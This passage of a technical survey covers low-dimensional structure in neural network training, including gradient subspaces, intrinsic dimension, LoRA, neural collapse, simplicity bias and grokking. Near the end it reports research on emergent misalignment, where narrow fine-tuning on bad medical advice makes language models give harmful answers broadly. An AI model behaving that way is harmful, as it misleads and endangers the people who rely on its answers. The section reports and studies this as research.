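The Hessian of a classifier usually has a few large eigenvalues, about as many as there are classes, and many small ones. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient lies along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. One of their networks was an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and about 89,600 weights. During SGD they repeatedly computed the top ten eigenvectors and the gradient on the whole training set. The share of the gradient's squared length inside that ten-dimensional subspace started small and soon rose close to 1. After about 100 steps the subspace itself changed little, while the next ten eigenvectors kept changing. The same thing happened in two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10.

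They reasoned that a step using only the part of the gradient inside the subspace should lower the loss about as much as a full step, in which case learning might happen almost entirely in ten dimensions.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tried it in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment. Once about 95% of the gradient's length lay in the top subspace, they changed the update rule in one of two ways. One version kept only the part of each step inside the subspace, which they recomputed every time. The other kept only the small part outside it.

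The first version stopped learning and its loss rose slowly, while the second trained as well as ordinary SGD. The switch came when the convolutional network had only 53% training accuracy and the transformer 69%, so this was not an effect of the last stage of training.

Song and colleagues explain the result with a valley-shaped loss, ½(1000x² + y²), which is steep in x and gentle in y. One training example adds 100xy to this loss and the other subtracts it. With a step size of 0.0001, full-batch gradient descent soon brings x close to zero and then moves slowly along the valley, so the gradient points along y. SGD uses one example at a time, and the extra term pushes x by 0.01y in one direction or the other at each step. These pushes keep x at a typical size of about 0.02y, where the x part of the gradient is more than 20 times the y part. Nearly all of the gradient therefore points across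 the valley, although all the lasting progress is along it.

Real networks behaved the same way. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch gradients, the gradient's alignment with the top subspace vanished almost at once, and it returned when they switched back, though the two methods followed nearly the same path. With large steps, full-batch gradients also align with the steep directions, because at the edge of stability the weights jump back and forth across the valley. Keeping only the part of each step along those directions still stopped training, as it did with momentum and Adam.

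*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) explains the failure through step sizes. The steep part and the flat part of a step each raise the loss when the step size exceeds a certain limit. The steep part has the lower limit until the alignment passes a critical value, which approaches 1 as the gap in curvature widens. Below that value, if the step size is between the two limits, moving along the steep directions raises the loss and moving along the others lowers it.

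Adam seems to benefit from this. In Song and colleagues' transformer, Adam with momentum and a nominal step size of 0.001 had an average effective step size of 2.66 in the flat directions and 0.0004 in the steep ones.

The number of steep directions probably comes from the data. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023) proves this for a one-layer classifier whose inputs form Gaussian clusters, one per class. The weights and the top Hessian directions settle close to the space spanned by the cluster centres. The optimiser aligns the gradient with those directions through noise or large steps.

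Neither requires labels that a network can generalise from. Gur-Ari and colleagues also measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the Hessian times the gradient. It was 0.96 or 0.97 for MNIST networks trained on true labels, and 0.86 for one trained on random labels. They estimated that a random vector in the top subspace would give about 0.87.

### One thin sheet of predictions

The training paths of networks with different architectures can't be compared weight by weight, but they can be compared through the networks' predictions. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, recorded the probability that each network gave to each class on all 50,000 CIFAR10 training images. Each image contributes nine free numbers, so each network is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions.

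They trained 2,296 configurations, which differed in architecture, size, optimiser, batch size, weight decay, data augmentation and random initialisation. They saved each one at about 70 moments during training, which gave 151,407 points, and then looked for a low-dimensional map that preserved the distances between the points.

| Predictions on | Preserved by 3 dimensions | Preserved by 50 dimensions |
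|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 training images | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR10 test images | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet training images | 84% | 96% |

The architecture accounted for most of the difference between training paths, followed by the optimiser. Weight decay and augmentation had little effect. A large residual network followed the same path as a small one but got further in the same number of steps. Networks that had first fitted random labels soon rejoined the common path. The collection of weight paths was not low-dimensional, because each new random start added new dimensions to it.

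Some of this thinness is almost automatic, because nearly every run starts by giving all classes equal probability and ends close to the same correct labels, and a bundle of paths with the same start and end tends to look thin. Mao and colleagues similarly interpret one of the three main dimensions as running from the starting predictions to the correct labels, and the other two as the directions in which paths leave the start and approach the end. They suggest that all the networks learn the same easy images first and the same confusing ones last.

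The shared sheet is also a poor predictor of test error. Median test error on CIFAR10 ranged from 9.6% for the large residual network to 39.7% for the fully connected one.

Physicists would call this pattern sloppy. The term comes from models of cell biology with dozens of unknown constants, whose predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of the constants and geometrically less on each further combination. These models are sloppy because they are rigid, meaning they can fit only a limited range of data. Neural networks can fit even random labels, so their low-dimensional structure needs another explanation. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* that it comes from the task.

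The low dimension may come from the inputs, whose correlation matrix shows how much the data vary in each direction. For CIFAR10 pixels, text embeddings and birdsong recordings, the eigenvalues of this matrix fall steeply across many orders of magnitude. Linear models trained on raw pixels also trace a sheet much like that of deep networks, even though they can't fit the labels perfectly, so the sheet doesn't require non-linear layers.

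Linear regression makes the mechanism explicit. Along an input direction with eigenvalue λ, each step of gradient descent with step size α multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αλ. Directions with large λ finish early, and those with λ far below 1/(αT) have hardly changed after T steps. If successive eigenvalues shrink by a factor e^(−c), starting from 1, the number of directions that have changed much is about

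ln(2αT)/c.

With a step size of 0.5 and 1,000 steps, this is 14 directions for c = 0.5 and 69 for c = 0.1. Training ten times as long adds only about 5 directions for c = 0.5.

The dimension of the sheet depends on this decay rate, the number of steps, and the size of the true weights relative to the starting weights. When the true weights are about nine or more times larger, Mao and colleagues find that fewer than three dimensions hold 95% of the variance across a wide range of decay rates and step counts. When the starting weights are large, the models begin in very different places and the sheet thickens.

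The data can't be the only cause. In the 2023 experiments, Mao and colleagues also trained networks on synthetic inputs with equal variance in every direction, and ten dimensions still preserved about 87% of the structure. They attribute the low dimension to both the spectrum of typical data and the usual practice of starting all networks near the same predictions.

The data's spectrum also links this measurement to the previous one. *The Hidden Geometry of Learning* (Mao, 2025) reports that the trained network's Hessian has the same pattern of eigenvalues as the input correlation matrix.

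### How many adjustable numbers a task needs

The intrinsic dimension of a task measures something else, namely how small a random slice of weight space can be and still contain a good solution. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, wrote the network's weights as

weights = starting weights + P × z,

where P is a fixed random matrix and z is a list of d numbers. Training adjusts only z. They increased d until the network reached 90% of the accuracy of the same network with all its weights free, and called that d the intrinsic dimension.

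The equation x + 2y = 5 has intrinsic dimension 1, because almost any line through the starting point crosses the line of solutions. In general, if the solutions fill an s-dimensional set in a space of D weights, a random slice needs about D − s dimensions to intersect that set. A low intrinsic dimension therefore means that good solutions are plentiful.

| Task | Network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
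|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, pixels shuffled | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST, pixels shuffled | Convolutional | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| MNIST, random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR10 | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |

The dimension depends on both data and architecture. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way does not change it for a fully connected network, whose structure does not depend on which pixels are neighbours, but raises it almost fivefold for the convolutional network. Random labels raise it about 250-fold, measured on the training images because no network can predict such labels on new images.

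The optimiser plays a smaller part, because the slice is random and fixed before training. Hundreds of random directions are enough to train on MNIST, whereas in Song and colleagues' experiment the ten steepest directions, recomputed at every step, were not.

Some subspaces work better for training than random ones, such as the 20-dimensional subspace that Xu and colleagues computed from the first gradient on Fashion-MNIST. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) measures how a small change in the starting weights alters the trained weights. Training shrinks the change in some directions (the "stable" ones), magnifies it in others (the "chaotic" ones) and leaves it almost unchanged in the rest. A small network could be trained using only about 300 stable directions or about 1,000 chaotic ones, but it needed about 4,000 when restricted to the rest.

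In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) took RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, and fine-tuned it to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. Adjusting 200 numbers gave 90% of the performance of adjusting hundreds of millions. That threshold is fairly easy to reach, because always giving the more common answer already scores about two thirds on this test. Larger models and models with longer pretraining needed fewer numbers. The low dimension in fine-tuning therefore comes largely from pretraining, which has already built most of the features the new task needs.

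### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, turned this into an everyday method. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains only a correction of low rank:

W + BA,

where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, the correction has 65,536 numbers in place of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000 and matched full fine-tuning on their tests.

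Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab found in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. LoRA fell behind when the dataset held more information than its low-rank correction could store. So the number of directions a task needs grows with how much there is to learn.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA adds strong new singular directions to the weight matrices and full fine-tuning does not, although the two methods scored equally. The success of LoRA therefore does not show that ordinary fine-tuning makes low-rank changes.

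Training a language model from scratch in low rank is a harder test. An optimiser called GaLore saves memory by projecting each weight matrix's gradient onto its r strongest directions, which it recomputes periodically. In *No Subspace to Track*, Thomas (2026) tested whether these directions are a stable property of the model. At a single training step of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, Thomas split a batch of text in two and computed the top 128 directions from each half. Only about 39 directions appeared in both halves, and the distance between the two subspaces was 0.73 of the maximum possible. Over a whole interval between recomputations, the subspace moved 0.74 of the maximum, so most of this apparent movement was sampling noise.

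Between a few and about 20 directions hold half of the gradient's squared norm. The remaining singular values decline smoothly, with each one near the cut-off at 128 only about 0.5% smaller than the one before, so the cut-off doesn't mark a natural boundary. Averaging 64 gradients would shrink pure noise by a factor of 8, but it shrank the tail by a factor of only about 2.5 to 4, so most of the tail is signal.

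Thomas found the same pattern in models from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and it became stronger with size. GaLore still works because its changing subspace always captures a roughly constant share of the gradient. As of 2026, low rank is a proven way to reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning, but pretraining gradients have a small reproducible core and a long tail that no fixed rank captures.

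### Rank inside the network

A low-rank update can leave a high-rank network, so the rank of weights and representations has to be measured separately. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh et al., 2021) found that deeper networks have features of lower effective rank, both at random initialisation and after training. The part of the effect present at initialisation must come from the architecture. Yunis tracked the singular values of weights in image classifiers, image generators, speech recognisers and language models, linked their behaviour to weight decay, and found higher ranks after training on random labels.

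Low rank does not appear in every network. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, tracked the representations in 4,084 small networks. Each was trained on 32 examples of 64 random inputs, labelled by a linear rule whose rank they varied. They mainly measured the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one, and took the lowest value among the layers.

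| Course of the stable rank | Share of runs | Runs with training loss below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 1.5 | 42.75% | 35.11% |
| Falls to 1.5 or lower, then recovers | 4.58% | 82.89% |
| Stays low | 25.59% | 40.96% |
| Stuck at rank 1 | 27.08% | 0.90% |

Most of the networks stuck at rank 1 already had rank 1 at the first measurement. This happened more often in deeper networks and less often in those with residual connections, so architecture and initialisation were the cause, and the low rank was a defect. The experiment covers only tiny networks. The last column measures fit to the training data, so it does not show which runs would have predicted well on new data.

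### Neural collapse

The most regular structure appears in the last hidden layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making errors on the training set. Four things happened together:

- The features of all training images in a class shrank towards a single point, the class mean.
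- The class means moved to equal distances from their common centre and equal angles from one another. With ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees, the widest that ten directions can all have at once.
- The weights of the output layer lined up with the class means.
- The network's decision came to match a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest mean.

Ten equally spread class means span nine dimensions, however many neurons the layer has. A simple model that accounts for this treats the last-layer features as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any features at all, and minimises the usual loss plus weight decay. The minimum is exactly the collapsed arrangement. Nothing in the model depends on the images, so collapse comes from the loss, the weight decay and the flexibility of the earlier layers. As this predicts, *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse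 with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) reports collapse in networks that had memorised random labels.

Researchers then saw collapse in earlier layers too, and called this deep neural collapse. Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert (2024) proved in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias* that it is not optimal in networks with more than two layers and more than two classes, as researchers had expected it to be, because solutions of even lower rank have a lower regularised loss.

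Five neurons can represent ten classes without a separate direction for each class. The numbers 1 to 5 form exactly ten pairs, so each class can switch on a different pair of neurons. In the next layer, the neuron for the pair (1, 2) adds the first two activations and subtracts half the total activation of all five. It gets 2 − 1 = 1 for its own class, 1 − 1 = 0 for a class that shares one number, and 0 − 1 = −1 for a class that shares none. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so each class activates only its own neuron. Under weight decay, each middle layer adds roughly its rank to the penalty, as in Jacot's bottleneck argument, so a deep enough network has a smaller penalty if it carries five directions instead of ten.

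Yet networks in practice often do show deep neural collapse. Garrod and Keating replied in 2026 that under the cross-entropy loss it remains a stable critical point, though not the best one. Gowda and Mittal summarise their result as showing that it also has a larger basin, so training is more likely to end there. Weight decay determines which solution has the lowest regularised loss, but the shape of the loss surface determines which one gradient descent reaches, and here that is not the solution of lowest rank.

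### The neural feature ansatz

Neural collapse describes the last layer. For any layer, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*, proposed a formula that links the weights to the function the network computes:

WᵀW ∝ (average of g gᵀ over the training inputs)^α

W is the layer's weight matrix, g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input, and α is a positive power, often ½. The left side shows which input directions the layer amplifies, and the right side shows which directions the network's output is sensitive to. An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer, and here the guess is that the two sides are proportional.

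For the target y = x₁x₂ with independent Gaussian inputs, g is (x₂, x₁, 0, …, 0). The average of g gᵀ has ones in its first two diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is 2, the number of relevant directions. By the formula, a trained first layer should then respond only to the first two inputs, and equally to both.

The exponent α can be derived for a two-layer linear network. When a mode of strength s has balanced weights, each weight is √s, so the left side is s. The output's gradient is s, so the average on the right is s², and α must be ½. With N layers, α is 1/N.

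Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a high correlation between WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix, and the average of g gᵀ, where g is the gradient of the prediction with respect to that layer's input. The correlation held in trained fully connected networks and in large pretrained ones. They also showed that a model can learn such features without gradient descent on weights. They fitted a kernel method, computed the average of g gᵀ from its predictions, used it to reweight the inputs, and repeated. This procedure learned features similar to those of neural networks and performed very well on tabular data. The low rank here follows from a target that depends on few directions and any training method that amplifies the directions the current predictor uses.

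The formula is not exact. Boix-Adserà, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *FACT*, derived an alternative from weight decay. If training with weight decay of strength λ has stopped, the pull of the decay must cancel the gradient of the loss. Multiplying that balance by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of (gradient of the loss with respect to h) hᵀ,

where h is the layer's input. This holds wherever training has converged, and it matched trained networks more closely than the ansatz did. It also explains why the ansatz holds in most settings and where it can fail.

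### Low dimension and low test error

None of these measurements can show that low dimension causes low test error, because something else may cause both. Orderly labels may produce both the low ranks Yunis measured and the good predictions, and the same doubt applies to intrinsic dimension. The architecture could also be responsible. On CIFAR10, a convolutional network has a lower intrinsic dimension and a lower test error than a fully connected one, and its built-in treatment of neighbouring pixels could produce both.

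Measurements of trained networks can rule out the claim that low-dimensional structure is enough for generalisation, because gradients line up with a few steep directions of the loss and last-layer features collapse even when the labels are random and the network cannot generalise.

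## Experiments that test whether simplicity causes good generalisation

Researchers have run experiments to test whether simplicity itself improves generalisation. Some change only the task, so that the simplest rule is no longer the best one. Others change only how strongly training favours simple solutions.

### A simple feature among complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built two-class datasets in which several features predict the label equally well. In one, each example has 50 input numbers. One number is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. For each of the other 49, the two classes alternate over five intervals, so separating them with that number alone takes four thresholds. Any one of the 50 numbers is enough to classify every example correctly.

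To test which input features a trained network relied on, they replaced a feature's values with values from other, randomly chosen examples. This breaks the feature's link to the label without changing anything else about it. They then computed the AUC, which is 1 when the network's outputs rank the two classes perfectly and 0.5 when the ranking is random.

Randomising the simple feature reduced the AUC to 0.5. Randomising all the complex features left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the networks' outputs. The result was the same with 249 complex features. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy on the same number of examples without the simple feature.

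The same thing happened with images. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a car or truck below, always paired the same way. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only useful information in the picture.

This preference makes the networks fragile. A classifier that averaged all d features would have a margin that grows like √d, so with 50 features an attacker would have to change the input about seven times as much to fool it as to fool a classifier that uses one feature. Shah and colleagues searched for a single small change that would fool the network on most inputs. In the 50-number dataset, 99.6% of that change fell on the simple feature.

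A preference for simple features can also lower ordinary test accuracy. In one experiment, the simple feature was useless for 10% of the examples, so a network relying on it would be right on 90% plus half of the rest, or 95%. The complex features still predicted every label perfectly, though each now needed six thresholds. After a search over training settings, the networks scored 94 to 95% on new data and still ignored the complex features. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had memorised many of the ambiguous examples instead of learning to classify them from the complex features.

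### The same bias without hand-made features

Shah and colleagues knew which features were simple because they had built them. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, gave a definition that works on any dataset. A network has the bias if two things hold for some small set of input directions:

- Its output stays nearly the same when everything outside those directions comes from a different example.
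- A new network trained only on what lies outside those directions still classifies well.

They proved that very wide two-layer ReLU networks have this bias in the rich regime, for data whose features are independent within each class. If one feature separates the classes with a single threshold and a wide enough margin, and gradient flow converges, the final network depends only on that feature, no matter how many other features separate the classes in more complicated ways.

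The experiments used a small two-layer network trained on 2,048 features per image from a pretrained classifier. The last column gives the network's accuracy after its inputs' values in all the discarded directions were replaced with those from another image.

| Images | Directions kept | Test accuracy | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of ImageNet classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% |
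| Ten ImageNet classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% |
| Water birds and land birds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% |
| Digit paired with car or truck | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% |

In the rich regime, the first weight matrix also became nearly low-rank. In the lazy regime its rank stayed high, but the network's output still depended mainly on a few directions.

Morwani and colleagues then trained a second network on the directions the first had ignored. The pair shared fewer mistakes than two independently trained networks, and their average was more robust to random noise.

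On ordinary photographs, this narrow focus may be temporary. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, edited images of one class so that each pixel's brightness distribution matched that of another class. Early in training, roughly from step 16 to step 4,096, networks assigned the edited images to the wrong class. Later they stopped doing so, because they had come to use more complicated patterns. Simple statistics can't fully separate natural classes, so networks have to learn these other patterns too. In Shah's data the simple feature already fits all or nearly all the examples, so training puts little pressure on networks to learn anything else.

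### Grokking

Sometimes a network moves in the opposite direction, from a complicated solution to a simple one. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. They represented the numbers as unrelated symbols, trained the network on half of the 9,312 possible equations, and tested it on the rest.

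The network's accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps on the half of the examples used for training. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become close to perfect. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking. The network first memorises the training set and later finds a solution to the same set that generalises, so researchers can study what causes the change.

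In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trained one small network to imitate another from 100 examples, varying the size of the starting weights and the strength of weight decay.

| Starting weights | Weight decay | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the usual size | None | Did not happen |
| Twice the usual size | 0.03 | Late |
| Twice the usual size | 1 | Earlier |
| Half the usual size | Any of the three | Early |

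Their explanation is that a network can fit the examples with large weights in many ways, most of them bad, while good solutions need weights of about a certain size. Training from a large start finds a nearby bad fit. Weight decay of strength γ then shrinks the weights exponentially, which takes a time of about

ln(starting size / required size) / γ.

For weights that start at twice the required size, this is 23 units of time at γ = 0.03 and 0.7 at γ = 1. In the experiments, the time to generalise was indeed inversely proportional to γ, while the time to fit the training set didn't depend on it. Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on MNIST by using only 1,000 images and large starting weights. They nearly removed it from an arithmetic task by holding the weights at a small size.

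Weight size alone can't be the whole explanation, because rescaling all the weights of a ReLU network without biases leaves its predicted classes unchanged. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) analyses smooth networks with the same scaling property. It proves that, with starting scale α and weak weight decay λ, training stays in the lazy regime until a time of about (ln α)/λ. Soon afterwards, it moves sharply towards a solution that has a large margin for its weight size. The theorem covers grokking as a change of implicit bias during a single run.

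### Making memorisation cheaper than the rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, measured simplicity as efficiency, meaning how strong an output a mechanism produces for a given weight size. For the same output strength, memorising needs larger weights with every extra example, while a general rule needs the same weight size however many examples it covers. Weight decay should therefore favour the rule above some critical number of examples and memorising below it.

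"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" measured how large a network's weights had to be to produce a given output on addition modulo 113. As the training set grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed larger weights for the same output, but networks that had learned the rule did not.

The theory also led to an untested prediction. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned addition perfectly and continued training them on only part of the addition table. When that part was too small, test accuracy fell from near 100% to near zero, which they called ungrokking. The threshold was sharp and did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as they had predicted. They also trained 200 networks on sets slightly above the threshold, and at least six ended with intermediate accuracy, as expected if the two mechanisms were about equally efficient.

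These results support a causal role for simplicity, because the experimenters changed which solution was simpler while keeping the rule and the architecture the same. They also show that a preference for simple solutions can make a network lose its ability to generalise well.

### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay is not necessary for delayed generalisation, however. Power and colleagues switched it off in their million-step run, which they used to show how late generalisation can begin. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves their explanation incomplete and suspect that gradient descent's own bias has a similar effect. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model in which delayed generalisation persists without weight decay, but regularisation determines whether the model can reach a given test score.

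*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) replaced weight decay with a penalty on either the ℓ1 or the nuclear norm. Networks still grokked modular addition, with longer delays when the penalty was weaker. With the ℓ1 penalty, the sum of squared weights rose as the network generalised. Generalisation therefore doesn't require a smaller sum of squares, and a penalty that directly favours sparse or low-rank weights can take the place of weight decay.

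When weight decay is present, it often sets the timing. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived the delay for linear models trained with momentum. It scales as

(1 − β)/(ηλ),

where β is the momentum, η the step size and λ the weight decay. With β = 0.9, η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, that is 10,000 steps. The measured delay in modular addition followed the same scaling. In these models, weight decay slowly removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the training predictions but spoils the predictions on new inputs.

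Low-rank stages don't seem to be necessary for generalisation either. According to *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), Muon-style updates can shorten the delay before generalisation, and late generalisation also occurs in models whose features never change.

### Strong feature learning with random labels

*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case against the claim that simplicity causes good generalisation. It distinguishes how much a network's features change during training from how much the change helps. It measures the benefit by subtracting the network's test error from that of its linear approximation, taken at the start of training.

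One of the tasks uses staircase functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term builds on the one before. With more than about 1,000 examples, networks had test errors orders of magnitude lower than the linear approximation. On CIFAR10, the two performed similarly with up to about 10,000 images.

Göring and colleagues then asked whether the usual measures of feature learning can distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on shuffled labels.

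- **Change in the features.** On CIFAR10, the linear approximation changed about as much with shuffled labels as with true ones. On staircase functions there was a difference, but it disappeared when they multiplied the network's output by 100, which had little effect on test error.
- **Few features in the last layer.** They counted how many last-layer features account for 95% of the learned function. This also failed to separate true labels from shuffled ones, in agreement with the earlier findings on neural collapse.
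- **Dimensions per feature.** With 20,000 staircase examples, the test loss was 0.0000002 for true labels and 6.4 for shuffled ones. But the last layer had the more compact pattern, with a few strong features and the rest near zero, when the labels were shuffled.

So neither compact features nor a large change in the features causes good generalisation by itself. Feature learning can still matter, since replacing the network with its linear approximation made staircase predictions far worse. Unlike the last layer, the first layer concentrated on a few important inputs when there were enough true labels, but not when the labels were shuffled. Göring and colleagues still advise against using this concentration as a measure of quality, because the important inputs are usually unknown and the output scale also affects the result.

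### A bottleneck in a recurrent network

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, report the opposite kind of result. They simulated six systems with three variables each, including the Lorenz equations, a well-known example of chaos. They placed each system in a 10-dimensional space at a random angle and added noise. They then trained a network on three of the systems to predict the next time step, and tested it on the other three.

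The network had 500 neurons with fixed, random recurrent connections. In one version, a trained bottleneck layer connected these neurons to the output. This version succeeded on new angles and new systems, while the version without the bottleneck fitted its training data but failed on both. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the bottleneck is necessary for this kind of generalisation.

The best width was 10, not 3, although the bottleneck's activity stayed effectively three-dimensional. This is because the systems can lie at any angle, while a fixed linear readout from three numbers can produce predictions in only one three-dimensional slice of the space.

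A width of 10 also does not restrict what the network can compute, because the bottleneck and the readout are both linear and the output has 10 numbers. A direct readout could represent the same functions, so the benefit must come from which of them training finds, much as depth affects the outcome in linear networks. The study is therefore evidence that learning a shared low-dimensional representation helps, but weaker evidence that the narrow width causes the benefit. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether a network could generalise in this way without a compressed representation.

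Other tasks need more than the low-dimensional part. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to find rewards by keeping track of their own movement. Low-dimensional activity encoded location, and changing that activity changed the networks' behaviour. But the higher-rank part of the connections corrected errors in the encoded location, which supported both precision and generalisation.

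### Narrow and broad rules in fine-tuned language models

In language models, the simpler of two rules can be the harmful one. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The medical examples fit the rules "give bad medical advice" and "give harmful answers in general" equally well.

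*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* finds that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets produces similar weight changes, which share a low-dimensional subspace.

A further experiment asked why training picks the broad rule. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and 40% of general ones. The experimenters then added a penalty for changing the model's answers outside medicine. This gave a narrow model, with bad answers to up to 65% of medical questions and none of the general ones. They compared the two solutions in three ways:

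- **Efficiency.** The broad solution had a lower training loss, and reached it with a smaller change to the weights.
- **Stability.** Random noise in the weight changes raised the loss of the narrow solution faster.
- **Further training.** When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became broadly harmful.

This is the same notion of efficiency that Varma and colleagues used for grokking. Part of the result is expected, because a solution found under an extra penalty rarely fits the data better than one found without it. The difference in weight size is more informative, because it suggests that pretraining had already given the model a compact representation of harmful behaviour in general, so that restricting the behaviour to medicine required larger weights.

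Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried 29 learning-rate schedules to find one that fitted the narrow data equally well but caused less misalignment elsewhere. None did, though they tested only one model and one kind of data. The effect is also sensitive to details. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment immediately, but much of the apparent improvement came from a difference in answer length.

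### Matching the bias to the rule

These studies changed different things and used different meanings of "simple", which accounts for much of their disagreement.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What "simple" meant | Effect on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Made the simple feature less reliable | Few thresholds | Accuracy stuck at 95% where 100% was possible |
| Varma and colleagues | Number of training equations | Small weights for a given output | Rule kept above a threshold, lost below it |
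| Göring and colleagues | True or shuffled labels | Few strong features | Good only with true labels |
| Rajpal and Goodman | Added a trained bottleneck | Three-dimensional activity | Success on new angles and systems |
| Lyu and colleagues | The true rule | Few non-zero weights | Late training helped or hurt, depending on the rule |

In the cleanest comparison, Lyu and colleagues trained the difference-of-squares model that Woodworth and colleagues studied, using large starting weights and weak weight decay. They proved that training first finds the classifier with the largest margin relative to its ℓ2 norm, then moves towards the one with the largest margin relative to its ℓ1 norm.

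In one task, only 3 of 100,000 input features determined the label, and there were 256 training examples. Ignoring constants, the solution learned early in training needs about 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 examples to generalise, and the one learned late needs about 3² × ln(100,000) ≈ 100. Consistent with these estimates, the model quickly fitted the training set but failed on new data, and later its test accuracy jumped to 100%.

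In another task, the classes lay far apart along a direction that involved all the inputs. Here the early solution was correct, and test accuracy reached 100% immediately. With more training, accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance. Lyu and colleagues call this misgrokking. The model became simpler by the ℓ1 measure in both tasks, but whether this improved test accuracy depended on the true rule.

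Simplicity therefore helps when the true rule is simple in the same sense as the solutions that training tends to find. In these experiments the researchers knew the true rule because they had written it. Nobody can write down the rule for photographs or text, so the main evidence that it is simple in this sense is that the networks generalise, which is what its simplicity is supposed to explain.

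## Experiments that replace gradient descent with random sampling

Guess and check trains a network by drawing all its weights at random, and redrawing them until the network fits every training example. It uses no gradients, so training doesn't pass through saddles or stages, and it favours some solutions over others only because random draws land on them more often. If the networks it finds predict new data as well as those trained by gradient descent, then gradient descent's implicit bias can't be the main reason that networks generalise.

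The volume hypothesis predicts this outcome. It holds that most of the volume of weight space that fits real data also generalises well. In its strongest form, it implies that the choice of optimiser hardly matters for generalisation. Weights that fit the training set but fail on other data do exist, but they occupy so little volume that only a search designed to find them would succeed.

### Many weight settings, few functions

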